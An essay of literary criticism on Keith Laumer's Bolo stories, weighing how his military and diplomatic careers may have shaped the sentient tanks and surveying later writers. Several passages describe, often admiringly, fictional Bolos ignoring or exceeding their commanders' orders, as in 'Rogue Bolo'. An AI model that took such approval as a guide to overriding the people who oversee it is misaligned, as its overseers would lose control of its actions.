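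The stories give ample evidence for the second warning in the Baron, the incompetent rulers of *Rogue Bolo* and the greedy officials in "Final Mission". The evidence for the first comes mainly from "The Last Command", where the choice between laws and virtues could decide whether the city survives. One of Asimov's robots would have had to stop as soon as it realized there were people in the "fortress". Bravery and dedication wouldn't require a machine to stop, since soldiers with those virtues attack fortresses.

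Short SF Reviews' *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* (2022) likewise reads the story as a warning against leaving intelligent weapons behind after a war. The reviewer was surprised that the editors of the anthology *The World Turned Upside Down* had concentrated on the story's sense of duty and found the machines rather sympathetic. But the warning works because the Bolo is sympathetic. If it were mad or wicked, the obvious remedy would be to build a better one, but this Bolo is already about as good as a soldier can be.

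The series as a whole, though, is mostly admiring of the Bolos. Weber calls them better than their creators and notes that they keep defending people who have betrayed them out of cowardice, greed or panic. Laumer also makes things turn out well when a Bolo goes beyond its orders in "Combat Unit", "Field Test" or *Rogue Bolo*, just as he does when Retief ignores an ambassador. Brown is right that Laumer saw the danger, but Laumer let it become serious only once or twice.

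Brown wrote in 2016 that humans still decided when a drone should fire. He expected enemies to learn to jam the operators' signals, which would tempt armies to let the machines decide for themselves. In 2022, Short SF Reviews wrote that autonomous drones were already in use to some extent. Brown doubts that anyone will ever build a machine as loyal and wise as a Bolo. "The Last Command" suggests that wisdom would be harder to achieve than loyalty, because its Bolo is completely loyal and still marches on the wrong city.

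### Later writers and *Ogre*

Since Laumer's death in 1993, other writers have produced far more Bolo fiction than he did. Baen Books had published four volumes of new stories by 1997, from *Honor of the Regiment* to *Last Stand*, and in 2016 Brown counted six anthologies and seven novels. Weber writes that Baen tried to bring some order to the Bolos' history, because so many authors inventing their own models would soon have confused everyone. His 2010 collection includes a technical history by "Felix Hermes", a pen name that plays on Laumer's fondness for Mercury Cougar cars.

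Readers often credit Laumer with things that these later writers made up. He took the series as far as the Mark XXXIII, but William H. Keith has a story about a Mark XLIV. In a Weber story that Baen Books put online, models before the Mark XXIV have trouble telling an unauthorized visitor from a hostile one. This is much like Jackson's problem with the sentry, except that Weber's engineers eventually fix it. In Weber's "Miles to Go" (1995), a program erases a Bolo's mind if it refuses an authorized order. The program kills a Bolo named Nike for disobeying a traitorous officer.

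Steve Jackson's board game *Ogre* came out in 1977, the year after Laumer's first Bolo collection. One player controls a single giant robot tank, and the other defends a command post with ordinary tanks and infantry. Fans of the Bolos often see the game as a descendant of the stories, and two readers drew the same link in comments on Brown's review. C. Ben Ostrander instead used the game to introduce wargamers to the stories when he reviewed the collection in *The Space Gamer* in 1977. He said a Bolo was somewhat like an Ogre, and on those grounds recommended the book to people who might never have heard of Laumer.

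## Did military and diplomatic service shape the Bolo stories?

Laumer spent about ten years in uniform, which probably influenced his stories about soldiers. But the writers who link the Bolos to his career infer the connection from the stories and his résumé, and none of them quotes Laumer on where the Bolos came from. The fullest explanations come from David Weber and William H. Keith, novelists who continued the series, and from G. W. Thomas, who wrote the survey *Bolos*.

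Laumer wrote a short account of his service that doesn't mention tanks or combat. The writer Harlan Ellison printed it unchanged in *Dangerous Visions 3* in 1967. Laumer joined the army at eighteen and saw Texas, Georgia, Germany, France, Belgium, Holland and Luxembourg. In 1953 he became an Air Force first lieutenant, before he could be drafted for a third world war that didn't happen. He spent a year "in solitary on a rock in Labrador", two years in Burma and, after rejoining the Air Force, a tour in London. He divides humanity into decent people and sons of bitches and says that every nationality has both in equal measure, though he found slightly more sons of bitches in the Foreign Service.

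### Stupid superiors

Weber thinks Laumer had little respect for the most senior military officers. He points to the silly names Laumer gave them, and to plots in which a subordinate does the essential job despite an incompetent high command. William Keith traces the same contempt to both Laumer's military and his diplomatic service. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview About Keith Laumer* (2024), he says that the Air Force "would have focused his opinion" of stupid senior officers, because every armed service promotes some people beyond their abilities. He knows the fiction well, having written three Bolo novels and one about Retief, but "would have" suggests he is guessing, and he gives no incident from Laumer's own service.

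The dates give little support to the theory that Laumer's service led him to write about foolish commanders. He published "Combat Unit" and "The Night of the Trolls" by 1963, about when he was an Air Force captain, and neither has a fool in command of the Bolos. The Bolo in "Combat Unit" trusts its old commander. The bad leaders come later, in "Field Test" (1976) and especially *Rogue Bolo* (1986), when Laumer had been a civilian for ten and then twenty years. A serving captain had good reason not to mock generals in print, so the early stories don't prove that he respected them. But he didn't start mocking them as soon as he was free to, since "The Last Command" (1967) and "A Relic of War" (1969) don't depend on a stupid officer either.

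The case for influence is much stronger for Laumer's diplomatic service than for his military service. He complained about the Foreign Service by name and was publishing satires of it within a couple of years of leaving. There is no comparable remark about the Air Force, and he chose to go back to it.

### Neglected veterans

Humans repeatedly betray the Bolos, who defend them anyway. Weber reads this as at least partly a comment on how American society treated its armed forces in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Bolos*, Thomas similarly calls the abandonment of the damaged machine in "The Last Command" an analogy for the public's lack of interest in veterans.

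This can't explain how the series began. "Combat Unit" appeared in 1960, when the president was a retired general and more than four years before American combat troops landed in Vietnam. In that story the enemy captures the machine, and its own side is unable to search for it but does not betray it.

"The Last Command" fits better, since the authorities bury the Bolo to save money and Sanders has had a dreary old age. But the story appeared in the January 1967 issue of *Analog*, so Laumer must have written it by 1966, before the worst of the national quarrel over Vietnam. Its war ended more than seventy years before the story opens, which makes Sanders closer to a forgotten veteran of the First World War than to a young man coming home to protests. William Keith says that Laumer's military and political stories responded to the chaos of the 1960s by making fun of it, but "The Last Command"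 isn't satirical.

The publication date of "A Relic of War", October 1969, fits Weber's reading. The plot fits less well, because the townspeople are fond of Bobby and the government wants him disabled. Perhaps Laumer had in mind a public that likes old soldiers as long as they seem harmless and changes its mind when it sees what they can do. That would be a sharper criticism of the public than accusing it of simple ingratitude, and it would apply to almost any country after almost any war.

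Weber and Ellison also disagree about the period. In Baen Books' *Preface*, written in 2001 for another Laumer collection, Weber recalls an era of distrust and even contempt for heroic virtues, in which Laumer fit uncomfortably. Ellison, who had met Laumer, was writing at the time. In his introduction to *Nine by Laumer* (1967), he says that he shares Laumer's philosophy and calls theirs a time "silly enough to revere politicians, soldiers" and others. Some of the politics may be Ellison's own. Laumer could also have thought that the country made too much of soldiers in general and did too little for the old and damaged ones. But it is hard to see him as a straightforward defender of the military's reputation if a friendly colleague thought he found reverence for soldiers silly.

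### Why tanks?

Laumer served in the Air Force twice, and he published about two dozen model aircraft designs between 1956 and 1962. A member of the Science Fiction Book Club asked William Keith why someone with that background had made the Bolo a tank.

He answered that ground combat brings enemies close together, while ships now fight from beyond the horizon. He repeated a joke about bomber crews who fly 12,000 miles, drop their bombs from 30,000 feet and get home in time for dinner. A tank has to take ground and hold it, so its crew may meet the enemy and its commander can be there in person. His example was Sanders climbing onto the radioactive Bolo to talk to it, which nobody could do with a B-52 in flight.

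This is a convincing explanation of why the stories work. Even "Combat Unit", which has no human commander on the scene, begins with the enemy's mechanical arms reaching for the machine. But the explanation is about storytelling. If it is right, Laumer chose tanks because the kind of war he knew professionally made worse stories, and his Air Force career shaped the Bolos mainly by showing him what to avoid.

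Thomas points instead to the Second World War. He notes that Laumer nearly always sets the stories after the heyday of the great tanks, and suggests that Laumer was looking back at the tanks of his youth. Thomas argues that by 1960 nuclear missiles had made real tanks seem minor, however much Laumer liked them. A reader who commented on Brown's review similarly said that the word "Dinochrome" suggested fossils to him.

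Thomas is right about the nostalgia, but a Bolo is an unusual kind of obsolete weapon. Laumer's tanks have usually outlived the society that needed them or could afford to maintain them, rather than losing out to a better weapon. In "Combat Unit", the old machines are far more advanced than anything either side can still build. Bobby is slow and elderly but can still beat the enemy when it wakes, and Denny advances through nuclear bombardment. Brown connects the tanks' size to the Cold War, when each side competed to build bigger and more powerful systems. That suits Denny's story especially well, since Brown reads it as a war between a western Concordiat and an eastern People's Republic. Laumer could easily have started with a tank he remembered from 1945 and enlarged it to suit the age of the hydrogen bomb.

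None of the biographies places Laumer in an armored unit, and he doesn't claim to have served in one. In his own note he mentions only "the army", which could mean the ground forces or the Army Air Forces. Thomas's theory could still be right even if Laumer never drove a tank, because an American soldier in Belgium, Luxembourg and Germany around the end of the war would almost certainly have seen tanks, including wrecked ones. It is less certain that he saw them fighting, because his time at Indiana University may have delayed his arrival in Europe.

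Laumer's year in Labrador may be as relevant as his time in wartime Europe. "Combat Unit" ends with its narrator facing decades of waiting at a freezing outpost. Laumer, who compared his year on a northern rock to solitary confinement, may have found that situation easy to imagine. This is only a guess, but it concerns a posting he described, and it fits the first Bolo story better than any theory about Vietnam does.

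### Retief, the Bolos and their orders

Laumer's diplomatic career shows more clearly in a few places in the Bolo stories. "Final Mission" has a broken peace treaty and greedy officials, both of which would fit in a Retief story. But broken treaties are common in war fiction, and Laumer published this story almost thirty years after his posting to Burma. By then he could have based the officials on characters from his earlier books.

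The two series were connected from the start, as Bolos got their name in a Retief story, "Courier". Two readers discussing Brown's review recalled another, "Cultural Exchange", from the September 1962 *If*, in which Retief helps to prevent the deployment of some "Continental Siege Units", a term that Laumer also used for certain Bolos. In the satires, then, a good diplomat keeps these machines out of the wrong hands, while elsewhere Laumer was already writing about them as loyal heroes.

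Brown wonders how often Laumer, as a diplomat, wanted to punch someone instead of talking, and notes that Retief does things no real diplomat could. Readers admire Retief for ignoring his orders and the Bolos for keeping faith with those who gave them theirs, but Weber's account suggests that the two heroes are much alike. That makes it harder to argue that Laumer learned disobedience in the embassy and obedience in the Air Force. Weber describes both heroes as lone wolves with an inflexible will, and in the 2001 preface he gives Laumer's heroes a common code of self-reliance, gallantry and devotion to principle, however unfashionable. For Weber, the Bolos differ from Retief mainly in their sacrifice, since they fight on without hope of surviving.

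Retief's superiors are usually nearby, giving him foolish instructions. The Bolos' superiors are often dead or centuries out of touch, which makes loyalty easier because they can no longer give foolish orders. The SF Encyclopedia describes the machines as loyal to "a long-vanished imperium". In *Rogue Bolo*, where a Bolo does have living fools over it, it ignores them much as Retief would. Bobby is the best counterexample, because he accepts a living official's decision to shut him down. On the whole, though, Laumer seems to have admired loyalty to a purpose more than obedience to a boss, in both soldiers and diplomats.

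### The lone hero of the magazines

He could have taken much of this from other fiction. File 770 says that his humorous stories share a voice common among the men who wrote for science fiction magazines in the 1960s, such as Randall Garrett, Mack Reynolds and Christopher Anvil. It compares his serious stories to Raymond Chandler's detective novels. The capable, wisecracking man who sees through his superiors was already a familiar character, so a writer could create one without having worked in an embassy. Weber likewise thinks Retief has countless forebears and resembles James Bond, but he finds no such obvious ancestors for the Bolos and considers them Laumer's more original creation.

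Laumer's own books are a better place to look for the origins of the Bolos. Bartholomew lists the very competent man surrounded by idiots as one of Laumer's favorite themes, and finds it in the Retief stories, *The Glory Game*, "Placement Test" and the Lafayette O'Leary books, which are slapstick fantasies far removed from military or diplomatic life. "Combat Unit" also closely follows the pattern that the SF Encyclopedia identifies in his serious novels. Its narrator wakes with most of its memory missing, realizes that it is in a trap, and turns out to be far more powerful than its captors supposed. Laumer repeatedly used this plot with human heroes, and he didn't need military experience to use it with a machine.

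The pattern doesn't explain the Brigade, however. Laumer's hidden supermen tend to end up above everyone else, secretly in control, but the machine in "Combat Unit", with its anthem and battle honors, wakes its comrades and is glad to have a commander again. Military life is a plausible source for that wish to belong, and this is probably the best argument that Laumer's service affected the Bolos. It isn't proof, since he could have found the same feeling in any regimental history.

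### An obedient warship

In his introduction to a Laumer story in *Dangerous Visions*, Ellison mentions the "dynachrome stories" and their "inherent warnings about the age of the computers". He must have meant the Bolos, because *Nine by Laumer* reprinted "Combat Unit" under the title "Dinochrome", according to the book database Worlds Without End. The description is odd for that story, because the thinking machine is the hero and the people who tamper with it get what they deserve. It suits "The Last Command" much better. The warning is Ellison's interpretation, and he doesn't attribute it to Laumer.

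The story Ellison was introducing, "Test to Destruction", comes closer to Laumer's own opinion. Its hero, Mallory, is leading a revolt when the dictator Koslo captures him and puts him in a machine that forces prisoners to talk. Meanwhile, an alien warship probes his mind to learn how to defeat humanity. Under pressure from both, Mallory breaks free and destroys the ship's ruling intelligence, and the thousands of lesser minds aboard accept him as their new master. The ship, which is 28 inches long, smashes through the palace wall, kills Koslo and waits for Mallory's next command.

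Three months later Mallory is the elected premier, and the ship hovers outside his window. Monica, the mother of his daughter, begs him to send it away, saying nobody should have such power. He refuses, and after she leaves he orders it to probe her apartments because he suspects her of plotting treason.

The warship never rebels or makes a mistake. It does whatever Mallory wants, which is why he is so dangerous. A Bolo's loyalties might get in a tyrant's way, as Caesar's do, but this ship is loyal only to its current master. In an afterword, Laumer writes that the danger in Mallory's total victory became apparent only at the end, and that the ultimate test of man is whether he can master himself. "It is a test which we have so far failed," he adds. He published this in the same year as "The Last Command", but he is writing about human beings with too much power. He doesn't discuss whether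 a machine could think or should control weapons.

Laumer had other chances to discuss the Bolos. Patrice Duvic interviewed him for the French magazine *Fiction* in 1971, and Paul Walker did so for *Luna Monthly* in 1973. Charles Platt profiled him in *Science Fiction Review* in 1982 and included him in the book *Dream Makers*. The material Bartholomew passes on from Walker concerns Retief and the Foreign Service, and from Platt he recalls a yard full of broken-down Cougars that Laumer hoped to repair when he recovered from his stroke. Laumer's readers have only inferred the connection between his service and the Bolos, and none of them cites any view of his on real machine intelligence. He may have explained what he meant by the Bolos in *The Best of Keith Laumer* (1976), for which he wrote a note on each story, including "A Relic of War".
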